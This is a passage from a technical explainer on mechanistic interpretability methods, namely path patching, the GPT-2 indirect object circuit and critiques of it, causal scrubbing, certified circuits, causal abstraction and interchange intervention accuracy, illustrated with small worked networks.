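If I is zero, the two effects add up. In the equality circuit, with B1 and B2 as the two states, I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, because raising B1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 when B2 is 1 and lowers it by 1 when B2 is 0. Yet neither state causes the other, since B1 depends only on A1 and A2, and B2 only on A3 and A4. Conversely, if one unit copies its value to a second unit, which alone sets the output, the first unit causes the second, but I = 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0.

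The value of I depends on how the experimenter measures the output. Suppose two components each add 2 to a logit that starts at 0. I is zero on the logit scale, but when the four outputs are converted to probabilities, they are 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, and I is about −0.28. The result for B1 and B2 is more robust because B1's effect changes direction with B2, and no rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs can remove that reversal.

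### Patching a single connection

To test whether one state causes another, the experimenter patches only the connection between them. In a simple network with input x, the first layer computes 2x and adds it to x, giving A = 3x. The second layer computes A² and adds it to A. For the base input 1, A is 3 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12. For the source input 2, the first layer computes 4 instead of 2. Patching that 4 in everywhere makes A equal to 5 and the output 25 + 5 = 30. If only the second layer receives the patched value, it computes 25, but this is still added to the original A of 3, so the output is 28. The path through the second layer therefore accounts for 16 of the total increase of 18.

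Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for transformers. They chose one attention head as the sender and one or more later components as receivers, and then did the following:

1. Run the network on the base and the source, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run it on the base again, giving the sender its source activation and holding every other attention head at its base activation. The MLPs recompute as usual.
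3. Record the inputs that the receivers would get in this run.
4. Run it on the base once more, give the receivers the recorded inputs, and let everything after them run normally.
5. Compare the output with that of the ordinary base run.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, so they cannot transmit the sender's effect. The effect measured in step 5 therefore reaches the receivers either directly or through MLPs.

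Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Their version tests the claim that only certain paths matter:

1. Write the network as a graph of computations.
2. Wherever several later steps use the same result, give each its own copy of the computation that produced it. Every path then starts from its own copy of the input. The network above becomes f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀, where f₀ and f₁ are its two layers.
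3. Choose the paths that are supposed to matter.
4. Give the base input to those paths and the source input to all the others.
5. Measure how far the output moves from the ordinary base output, and average over many pairs of inputs.

The result is the average unexplained effect, or AUE. Dividing it by the average total effect (ATE), the change when every path gets the source input, gives a score:

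Proportion explained = 1 − AUE/ATE.

Suppose someone claims that the second layer does not use the first layer's output. For the pair of inputs above, the test feeds 2 to x₃ and 1 to the rest, which gives 28 instead of 12. The unexplained effect is 28 − 12 = 16 and the total effect is 42 − 12 = 30, so the claim explains only 47 per cent of the total.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the score to correct an accepted account of induction heads. These heads continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", they help the model predict "athan". In the simplest account, a head in an earlier layer records at each token which token came before it. The induction head then finds the token that followed the earlier "N" and copies it. In a two-layer transformer, the paths in this account explained 28.2 per cent of what the two induction heads did.

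They then added paths on which other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens, which raised the score to 48.6 per cent. Letting the heads match three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2 per cent. One of the two heads also favoured tokens that are likely to recur whatever came before them, and including the paths for this effect brought the score to 73.5 per cent.

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the inputs tested, but the network may also use other paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that takes a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the components gets a perfect score, so the test doesn't reveal the others.

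### The indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues developed path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, such as "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a book to", a task they called indirect object identification. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm could solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left.

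"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the output. Its source sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so patching removed the information about which name was repeated. It first patched the direct connection from each head to the logits. Patching this connection sharply lowered the logit difference for three heads and raised it for two others.

The next step was to find which heads influence those three. An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, formed at its own position, with a key at each position up to that point. It reads a value from each of these positions. Patching connections into the three heads' queries identified four earlier heads. Patching into the values of those four identified four more, and patching into the keys of two of this second group identified another two. Further tests completed the set of 26. The table shows the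 circuit for the example sentence.

| Heads | Where they act | Where they mainly attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 previous token heads | "went" | First "John" | The preceding word, to the induction heads |
| 3 duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | The position of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads |
| 4 induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | The position of the first "John", to the S-inhibition heads |
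| 4 S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | A signal that steers the name movers away from "John" |
| 3 name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | A higher logit for "Mary" |
| 2 negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | A lower logit for "Mary" |
| 8 backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | A higher logit for "Mary" if the name movers are disabled |

Each connection in the table is a case of one state affecting another. Wang and colleagues also tested what some of the connections carry. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on the name itself or its first position. The researchers built sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original ones. This gave the following logit differences:

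| | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Reversed name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals matter, and position matters more. The same numbers also test for joint dependence: I = 3.55 − 1.77 + 0.99 − 3.16 = −0.39. This is small compared with the total change of 6.71, so the effects of the two signals are nearly additive, unlike those of B1 and B2 in the equality circuit.

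The position signal comes from the induction and duplicate token heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with a different position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the sentences instead had different names in the same positions, the drop was less than 8 per cent as large. These heads therefore pass on the name's position and very little about which name it is.

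Wang and colleagues unexpectedly found backup heads. When they disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, though Vaidvanathan and colleagues later found that not all of the backup heads were compensating.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three different names. The circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit difference. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a close match could not show that they had found every part of the circuit. They therefore disabled the same heads in both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. For random sets of heads, the results were close. A search for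 the worst case found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

The account did make a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. Inserting an extra mention of "Mary", in a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. An extra mention of "John" instead reduced the rate to 0.4 per cent.

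### Later tests of the circuit

The circuit became a standard test case, but it is now less well regarded as a complete explanation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed how much the 87 per cent score depended on the method. Wang and colleagues had described a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions specified by the circuit, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, meaning that the right name had a larger advantage in the circuit's output than in the full model's. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores, as did using activations from single sentences instead of averages.

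The average also obscured large differences between prompts. A circuit could average 100 per cent by recovering 200 per cent of the logit difference on half the prompts and none on the rest, without matching the model on any prompt. Miller and colleagues found a milder version of this problem, in which scores varied widely and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of per cent.

Ablation methods disagree partly because they test different claims. Setting the outputs of heads outside the circuit to zero tests whether the circuit contains both what makes the model expect a name and what makes it choose between names. Replacing those outputs with averages over similar sentences preserves the expectation of a name, so it tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation.

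In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits. A perfect circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse. Removing the circuit should leave a network whose performance is unrelated to the original's, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. Two hand-built circuits in small transformers passed all three tests. The indirect object circuit failed all three, and the researchers could remove about 20 per cent of its connections with little effect. However, it still matched the model more closely than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model's connections.

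*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuit's choice between the two names with GPT-2 small's choice on each prompt. With averages in place of the heads outside the circuit, the choices matched on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model got right but on only 15.2 per cent of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit chose the correct name on the other 84.8 per cent of the prompts that the model got wrong.

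Mistakes tend to have narrow margins that small changes can easily reverse, but the gap remained when the researchers compared right and wrong answers with similar margins. They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the mistakes when restored. On new prompts, restoring 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore includes much of what makes the model succeed at the task but omits computations that explain why it sometimes fails.

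### Causal scrubbing

Most of these tests check which components matter. They do not check what each component computes. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a way to test both together. The researcher draws a graph of the supposed algorithm and matches each of its variables to a component of the network. If the match is right, many activations should be interchangeable. A component that holds only B1 can take its activation from any input with the same value of B1, and a component that plays no part can take its activation from any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as possible in a single run:

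1. Choose a base input and start at the network's output.
2. Look at the components that feed into the current one. For each that is supposed to hold a variable, draw a random input on which the variable has the same value as on the base.
3. Repeat the procedure for that component, with the newly drawn input as its base.
4. For components that are supposed to be irrelevant to the current one, use their activations on another random input.
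5. Compute the current component from these replacements.

After many such runs, the researcher compares the network's average performance with its original performance. A correct hypothesis should leave the average unchanged.

In the equality network, the base input 0000 makes B1 and B2 both 1, and the output is 1. The procedure might draw 1101 for B1, because its first two digits match, and 0111 for B2, because its last two digits match. Each of these inputs would give output 0 by itself, but combining B1 from the first with B2 from the second gives 1, as on the base. If the network really compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and the researcher has mislabelled the two results as B1 and B2, then the first comparison gives 0 on 1101 and the second gives 1 on 0111. The scrubbed output is then 0 instead of 1, which reveals the mistake.

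The three pairings gave identical outputs on all sixteen inputs, so comparing outputs could not have exposed this error. Path patching is a simpler special case in which the researcher claims only that some paths are irrelevant, not which activations on the remaining paths are equivalent.

Redwood Research also applied the method to induction heads. *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a set of notes on the work, reports that the first hypothesis recovered 35 per cent of the model's performance and a revised one 86 per cent. As in the path patching study, the simple hypothesis left out several sources of information that the heads use.

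Passing causal scrubbing is informative only if the hypothesis is specific. If the hypothesis is that every detail of every activation matters, no replacements are allowed and it passes automatically. Gains on some inputs can also cancel losses on others, because the test compares averages. Since every replacement is supposed to preserve the output, the test never checks whether changing B1 changes the answer in the predicted way. It also can't fully determine what an activation represents. A component that holds 1 for "different" and 0 for "same" divides the inputs exactly as B1 does, so the test can't distinguish them.

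### Certified circuits

All these experiments use a finite sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the network on the sample may fail on an input very close to it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use software for proving properties of neural networks to rule this out over a continuous range. For an image classifier, the range Z might contain every version of a picture in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount ε. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the circuit, with the components outside it held at fixed values. The circuit is input-robust if

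‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where δ is the largest difference that the researcher will tolerate.

To prove this, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs over all of Z. If the bounds stay within δ, the outputs differ by at most δ for every input in Z. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the network's top class leads by more than 0.2 everywhere in Z, the circuit must choose the same class as the network for every picture in Z.

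A different certificate covers the values patched in from outside the circuit. The circuit's input stays fixed, while the other components may take any combination of activations that the network produces for some input in Z. The circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's for every such combination. As long as the patched values come from inputs in Z, a certified circuit can't have passed only because the experimenter happened to choose convenient ones. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on vision models, tiny perturbations broke the circuits they found by sampling, while their own method produced circuits with certificates.

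A certificate guarantees agreement within the stated range and tolerance. It does not identify the variables that the components hold, and more than one circuit can earn it. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that combines six components by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. From two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, the components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ = 0.

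The repeated terms cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Several smaller circuits do the same, and each is minimal in a different sense:

| Circuit | Sense in which it is minimal |
|---|---|
| v₁ to v₅ | Removing at least one of the components breaks it |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any single component breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | Removing any component or set of components breaks it |
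| v₁ | No smaller circuit works |

The last two descriptions agree with the network on every input, but one reads x₂ directly and the other recovers it from x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂. Proving that they agree with the network cannot show which one better describes a network that contains both.

For language models, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical guarantee instead of a proof over a continuous range. Each test copies the outputs of a few heads at the last token from a source run into a base run, and succeeds if the model then prefers the source's answer. The procedure keeps testing random pairs of prompts until there is enough evidence that some set of at most k heads succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. It has at most a 5 per cent chance of certifying a false claim. Estimating the success rate from a fixed batch of prompts is more common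 but much less reliable. When the true rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, using batches of 100 prompts led to the false claim being accepted 38 per cent of the time.

On the indirect object task, three heads were enough to transfer the answer in GPT-2 small at a threshold of 90 per cent, but no pair was. This is consistent with the circuit of 26 heads, because a few late heads can carry an answer that many earlier heads helped to produce. In seven larger models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims that a small set of heads suffices for one of three tasks. Each took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Showing that no smaller set suffices took more. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, whereas a single successful set is enough to prove that one exists.

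## Causal abstraction as a definition of implementing an algorithm

Showing that a few heads are enough to transfer an answer does not show what information those heads hold. The claim that a component plays the role of a particular variable in a particular algorithm is stronger, because it predicts the exact output of every patch.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the algorithm under test adds x and y, then adds z. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 6, 9. An experimenter patches the component thought to hold x + y. If it does, the patched network computes (4 + 6) + 3 = 13. A component that held only x would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and one that held y + z would give 1 + 15 = 16. The output changes from 6 in all three cases, so each component would count as a mediator, but only an output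 of 13 is consistent with the component holding x + y.

Causal abstraction turns this comparison into a definition. In this sense, a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the algorithm. (Whether implementation takes anything more is disputed.)

### Translating between two models

The definition relates two causal models. One, L, is detailed, like a network with all its activations. The other, M, is simple, like an algorithm with a few variables. In 2017 Rubenstein and colleagues proposed a condition under which both describe the same system, and called M an exact transformation of L. In the version given by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, two maps connect the models. The map τ translates a complete state of L, with a value for every variable, into a complete state of M. The map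 ω translates interventions on L into interventions on M. M is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω translates,

τ(L after i) = M after ω(i).

On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run and translates the resulting state. On the right, they translate the intervention first, then carry it out on the algorithm. Both routes must end in the same state. The maps may leave some of L's states and interventions untranslated, but every state and every permitted intervention of M must be the translation of one in L. If one intervention on L includes another, its translation must include the other's translation.

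*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) discusses an example that goes back to Rubenstein and colleagues. In the detailed model, 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign chooses its advertisements. The simple model divides the voters into three groups of 33. It records only the number of yes votes in each group and whether the petition passes, which takes at least 50 yes votes. Making any 20 members of the first group vote yes and the other 13 vote no translates into setting that group's count to 20 in the simple model. Changing a single vote has no translation, because it does not fix the count.

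The equation fails if the simple model omits a difference that affects the result. Suppose the first group has twenty yes votes, the other two groups have a total of 29, and the organisers count one voter in the first group twice. If the twenty yes votes include that voter's, the total is 50 and the petition passes. Otherwise, the total is 49 and it fails. Setting the first group's count to 20 would have to produce both results, so that count can no longer serve as a variable.

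Exact transformations can also be combined. If one links a computer's circuits to its machine code and another links the machine code to a program, together they link the circuits to the program.

### Matching units to variables

In 2019, Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter relation called constructive abstraction. The experimenter assigns each variable of M its own group of L's variables, with no overlap between groups, and may leave some of L's variables out. For each group, the experimenter also specifies a function that turns its activations into a value of the matching variable. These choices, called an alignment, determine τ and ω. M is a constructive abstraction of L if these maps satisfy the equation above. A network that mixes several of M's variables in the same units needs a learned map to separate them first.

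Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to ignoring some variables, merging others into groups, and then merging some of the groups' values. The last step raises the question of how finely to distinguish values. They illustrate this with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that a target's crimson color causes the bird to peck would be misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too.

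It is also possible to merge too many values, and one of the paper's own examples seems to do so. A small network computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with three units:

Y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and Y₃ = x₁ + x₂.

The maximum is half the sum of the three. Geiger and colleagues merge Y₁ and Y₂ into a variable that records only which number is larger, and present the result as a constructive abstraction. The variable is correct on every ordinary run, but it can fail when Y₁ and Y₂ are patched from a source run into a base run. Suppose the base is (2, 3) and the source is (5, 1). On the source, Y₁ is 4 and Y₂ is 0, so the patched network outputs (4 + 0 + 5)/2 = 4.5. The algorithm takes "the first number is larger" from the source and outputs the first number of the base, 2. The outputs differ because the network also uses the size of the difference, which the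 merged variable leaves out. A variable equal to x₁ − x₂ would pass the test.

### The equality network in numbers

The small hand-built network for the equality task does satisfy the definition. Here M is the equality circuit with B1, B2 and C. The network's first layer has four units:

H1 = ReLU(A1 − A2), H2 = ReLU(A2 − A1),
H3 = ReLU(A3 − A4), H4 = ReLU(A4 − A3).

Let D be H1 + H2, which is 0 if A1 and A2 are equal and 1 if they differ, and let E be H3 + H4, which does the same for A3 and A4. The second layer computes

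K1 = ReLU(D − E), K2 = ReLU(E − D), K3 = D, K4 = E,

and the output is

O = ReLU(K1 + K2 − 0.99 K3 − 0.99 K4).

An output of 0 means C = 1, and a positive output means C = 0. If neither pair differs, O is 0. If exactly one pair differs, O is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If both differ, the sum is −1.98, so ReLU sets O to 0. The network therefore gives the right answer on all sixteen inputs.

The alignment matches H1 and H2 to B1, H3 and H4 to B2, and O to C. It ignores the second layer. B1 is 1 if H1 and H2 are both 0, and 0 if one of them is 1.

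On the base input 1111, all the units are 0, so C is 1. On the source input 1011, H1 is 1 and H2 is 0. Patching these two values into the base run sets D to 1 and leaves E at 0. K1 and K3 are then both 1, so the output is 0.01 and C is 0. The algorithm gives the same result, because B1 from the source is 0 and B2 from the base is 1, so they are unequal.

The patching result rules out the alternative hypothesis that H1 and H2 carry "A1 equals A3", as part of the algorithm that pairs A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. A1 equals A3 on both inputs, so if that hypothesis were true, the patch would have changed nothing and C would have stayed at 1.

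The same result would follow if the two units carried the network's final answer, because the correct answer for 1011 is also 0. Patches from two more sources rule this out. The table shows C after patching H1 and H2 into the base run on 1111, followed by what each account of the two units predicts.

| Source | Actual C | A1 equals A2 | A1 equals A3 | A1 equals A4 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
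| 1011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1101 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only "A1 equals A2" is right every time, so these patches separate pairings that no ordinary input could tell apart.

With binary inputs, K1 + K2 would solve the task without the other two units. K3 and K4 become necessary in a larger version that Geiger and colleagues built, where the objects are shapes, each represented by a pair of numbers. The pentagon is (0.012, −0.301), the square (−0.812, 0.456) and the triangle (0.682, 0.333). D and E are now distances, each the sum of the absolute differences between the two shapes' numbers. The distance is 1.581 between the pentagon and the square, and 1.304 between the pentagon and the triangle. If these are the two pairs, both are mismatched and the answer should be yes, but K1 + K2 is 0.277, which would mean no. Subtracting 0.99 times each distance lowers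 the sum to about −2.58, which gives the right answer.

With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, so a test of one variable has 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. A test that patches both variables from separate sources has 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that their network matches the algorithm in every case.

### Which interventions count

An experimenter can set a unit to any number, but not every number translates into a value of the algorithm's variable. In the small equality network, suppose H1 is 0.001 and H2 is 0. If A3 equals A4, the output is 0.001 − 0.00099 = 0.00001, which is positive, so C is 0, as if B1 were 0. If A3 and A4 differ, the output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008. C is again 0, but this time as if B1 were 1, so no single value of B1 gives the network's result in both cases.

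No binary input makes H1 equal to 0.001, so this never happens on an ordinary run. Whether the network implements M therefore depends on which interventions the definition includes. Beckers and Halpern require a translation for every value that a group of units can take, so the network fails their test if H1 can be any non-negative number. Geiger and colleagues allow some values to have no translation, so the network passes. For interchange interventions, they translate only the activations that some input produces.

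Lorenz and Tull, who use category theory (a branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose), treat these as two separate relations. Constructive abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree whatever values a group of units takes. Interchange abstraction is weaker because it requires agreement only for values that the network itself produces on some input, but it may be all that an experimenter can check in practice. They also define a relation stricter than both, which requires each rule of the algorithm to match a part of the network, whereas the other two compare only the results of interventions.

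Geiger and colleagues show that several earlier methods are special cases of causal abstraction. A purely behavioural test treats the algorithm as a chain of two variables, input and output. A mediation test adds one variable between them, without specifying what it represents. Path patching uses interchange interventions in which the saved value comes from a patched run, like the inputs that Wang and colleagues recorded for their receivers. Causal abstraction can also test algorithms with more structure, whose variables have definite meanings.

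### Interchange intervention accuracy

Geiger and other researchers described interchange interventions in 2020, and in 2021 Geiger and colleagues connected them to the theory of causal abstraction. Their method was to align parts of a network with the variables of a readable causal model, and then patch each part to check that it had the effects of its variable. Large trained networks rarely pass every such test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* therefore introduced a score for partial success, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable V and its aligned units,

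IIA = (pairs of base b and source s for which κ(N(b, s)) = M(b, s)) / (all pairs tested).

N(b, s) is the network's output on b with the aligned units patched from s, and M(b, s) is the algorithm's output on b with V set to its value on s. κ converts the network's output to an answer, for example by choosing the class with the highest score. If the base and source are always the same input, patching changes nothing, and IIA is the rate at which the network's unpatched answers match the algorithm's.

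The small equality network has 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source inputs. Aligning H1 and H2 with "A1 equals A2" gives an IIA of 100 per cent. Aligning them with "A1 equals A3" gives 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The second alignment makes the right prediction only if A2 and A3 are equal in both inputs or unequal in both, which is true of half the pairs.

A network can also get every ordinary input right and still fall short of 100 per cent. *Inducing Causal Structure* gives the example of a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units are

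h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 on the input (1, 1) and at most 0.55 on the others, so the network is always right. The algorithm under test has one variable that copies x₁, aligned with h₁, and another that copies x₂, aligned with h₂. Now suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). Patching h₁ gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers "false". The algorithm combines x₁ = 1 from the source with x₂ = 1 from the base and answers "true".

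Each hidden unit contains a trace of the other input, and the sum exceeds 1 only when both traces are present. Of the 32 possible patches, 16 for each variable, 6 give the wrong answer, so IIA is 81.25 per cent. The values 0.45 and 0.5 both occur on ordinary inputs, but never together. Patching can therefore put the network in a state that no input produces, even when each patched value comes from a real run.

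An IIA of 81.25 per cent is only 6.25 points above the 75 per cent that a unit with no connection to the output would score here. Patching such a unit never changes the network's answer, and the algorithm's answer changes for only a quarter of the pairs, those where x₂ is 1 on the base and x₁ differs between the two inputs. The paper suggests that the higher the IIA, the more justified it is to reason about the algorithm instead of the network, but a score means little unless we know what an irrelevant component would get on the same pairs.

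A score below 100 per cent means that the network does not exactly implement the algorithm under the chosen alignment, but this can happen for several reasons. The algorithm may be wrong, or it may be right but the experimenter has picked the wrong units or only some of the right ones. The network may also follow the algorithm on most inputs and do something else on the rest. To separate these possibilities, the experimenter can check which input pairs fail. In the last case, failures should cluster on particular kinds of input.

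IIA is one way to measure approximate abstraction. In general, the experimenter chooses a distance measure for the two models' states, a probability distribution over interventions and a way to summarise the results. IIA counts each answer as right or wrong and takes the average. Beckers and others proposed using the largest error instead, which is stricter because a single large error may barely change an average. Geiger and colleagues suggest the choice should depend on the purpose. For safety, some kinds of input may require a perfect match, while errors on others may matter less.

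### What sampled pairs leave untested

An experimenter can test all 256 pairs for the small equality network, but a language model has too many pairs to test them all. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts and about 10^94 pairs of them, so researchers test a random sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen pairs all pass, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for pairs drawn in the same way.

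How the input pairs are chosen can hide a completely wrong account. Suppose every test of the equality network uses inputs in which A2 and A3 are equal. There are eight such inputs, which form 64 pairs. On all 64, "A1 equals A3" correctly predicts the result of patching H1 and H2, so its IIA is 100 per cent. An input in which A2 and A3 differ, such as the source 1011, can expose the mistake.

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises a similar objection to the whole approach. Someone who understands a network's mechanism should be able to predict its output on new inputs. But an algorithm can pass the test on one set of inputs even though it has the wrong variable as the cause of the output, and then predict wrongly on others. The post treats this as a fundamental limitation, but any method that tests a limited set of inputs has the same problem,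 and causal abstraction at least requires the researcher to state which inputs and interventions a claim covers. Testing pairs on which rival accounts disagree, as in the table above, also reduces the risk.

Even a test of every pair can miss a mismatch between the network and the algorithm if it patches one variable at a time. For example, the equality network could have extra units that compare B1 and B2 with the original inputs and reverse the answer if both are wrong. Patching either variable alone makes at most one of them wrong, so each variable would have an IIA of 100 per cent. Patching both from other inputs could trigger the reversal, and the network's output would then differ from the algorithm's.

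IIA also compares only final outputs, while exact transformation requires every variable to match. In an algorithm with several steps, a patch at the first step should change the second step's variable in the predicted way, but comparing final outputs does not test this.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

The same comparison can serve as a training objective. In interchange intervention training, which *Inducing Causal Structure* introduced, researchers choose an algorithm and decide in advance which units should hold each variable. They then repeat the following steps:

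1. Draw a base input and a source input.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with the chosen variable taken from the source, and record its answer.
3. Run the network on the base with the aligned units patched from the source.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network's answer moves closer to the algorithm's.

The patched values come from the source run, so the weights that produced them are adjusted through both that run and the base run. If the total error over all pairs reaches zero, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network.

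A single training step repairs the network for "both inputs are 1". It raises the main weights from 0.45 and 0.5 to 0.5012 and 0.5512, makes small changes to the output weights and lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.9488. The patch that gave 0.95 now gives about 1.08, well above the threshold. IIA rises to 100 per cent, and the network still gets every ordinary input right, but the traces of 0.05 remain. A unit can therefore carry information besides its assigned variable even when IIA is perfect, as long as that information doesn't change any answer.

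The researchers also applied the method to larger networks. In one task, the input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determines which of the others is the answer. The answer is the top right digit if the top left is 0 to 3, the bottom left if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom right if it is 7 to 9. The algorithm has a variable for each of the four digits. Suppose the top left digit is 2 in the base input and 5 in the source input. Patching the units for that digit should make the network output the base's bottom left digit instead of its top right one. The other two tasks involved following written instructions in a grid world and judging how two sentences are related in meaning.

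The paper compared this training with two alternatives that also use knowledge of the algorithm. In multi-task training, the network learns to make the intermediate variables readable by a probe, but it need not use them to produce its answer. Data augmentation uses the algorithm to generate extra training examples, without changing the network's internal states. Interchange intervention training did best in all the experiments, both on generalisation and on how closely the network matched the algorithm.

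These results show that networks can learn a prescribed structure when training rewards it, but not that ordinary training produces it. Researchers choose where each variable should go in such networks, so the networks can help them check whether other methods find variables in the right places.

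## Variables spread across many neurons

Ordinary training does not assign variables to particular neurons. A variable is usually spread across many neurons, each of which also holds parts of other variables.

Variables can be spread across many neurons because training adjusts the weights only to improve the output, and a network can arrange the same information in many ways without changing its output. Suppose that later components read a layer only through weighted sums. Rotating the layer's activations mixes the neurons, but adjusting the weights in those sums can compensate exactly, so nothing in training favours one variable per neuron. A transformer's residual stream is close to this case. Inside an MLP, a variable is more likely to line up with particular neurons, because functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately.

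Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with another network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

which are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. The sum is 1.88 on the input (1, 1) and at most 1.28 on the others, so the network is always right.

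As before, the algorithm's two variables copy x₁ and x₂. Aligning them with h₁ and h₂ fails when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Patching h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers "false", while the algorithm answers "true". Of the 32 possible patches of a single unit, 30 agree with the algorithm, an IIA of 93.75 per cent. Rotating the units back gives two new coordinates:

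y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂.

Taking y₁ from the source and y₂ from the base, then converting back to h₁ and h₂, gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true". All 32 patches now agree with the algorithm. The network had followed the algorithm, but no single neuron held either variable.

### Alignment maps

The re-description in this example is an alignment map, an invertible function R that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter assigns some of those coordinates to a variable and then carries out an interchange intervention on them:

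1. Run the network on the base and the source, and save the layer's activations, h(b) and h(s).
2. Compute the new coordinates, R(h(b)) and R(h(s)).
3. In the base's coordinates, replace those assigned to the variable with the source's values.
4. Apply the inverse of R to get ordinary activations, put them into the base run and let the later layers compute the output.

R has to be invertible so that step 4 gives a definite result and the coordinates outside the swap lose nothing. If R is a rotation, the four steps reduce to

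h* = h(b) + WWᵀ(h(s) − h(b)),

where the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. The patch moves the base activation towards the source along those directions and leaves it unchanged in every direction perpendicular to them. Patching whole neurons is the special case in which each direction is a single neuron.

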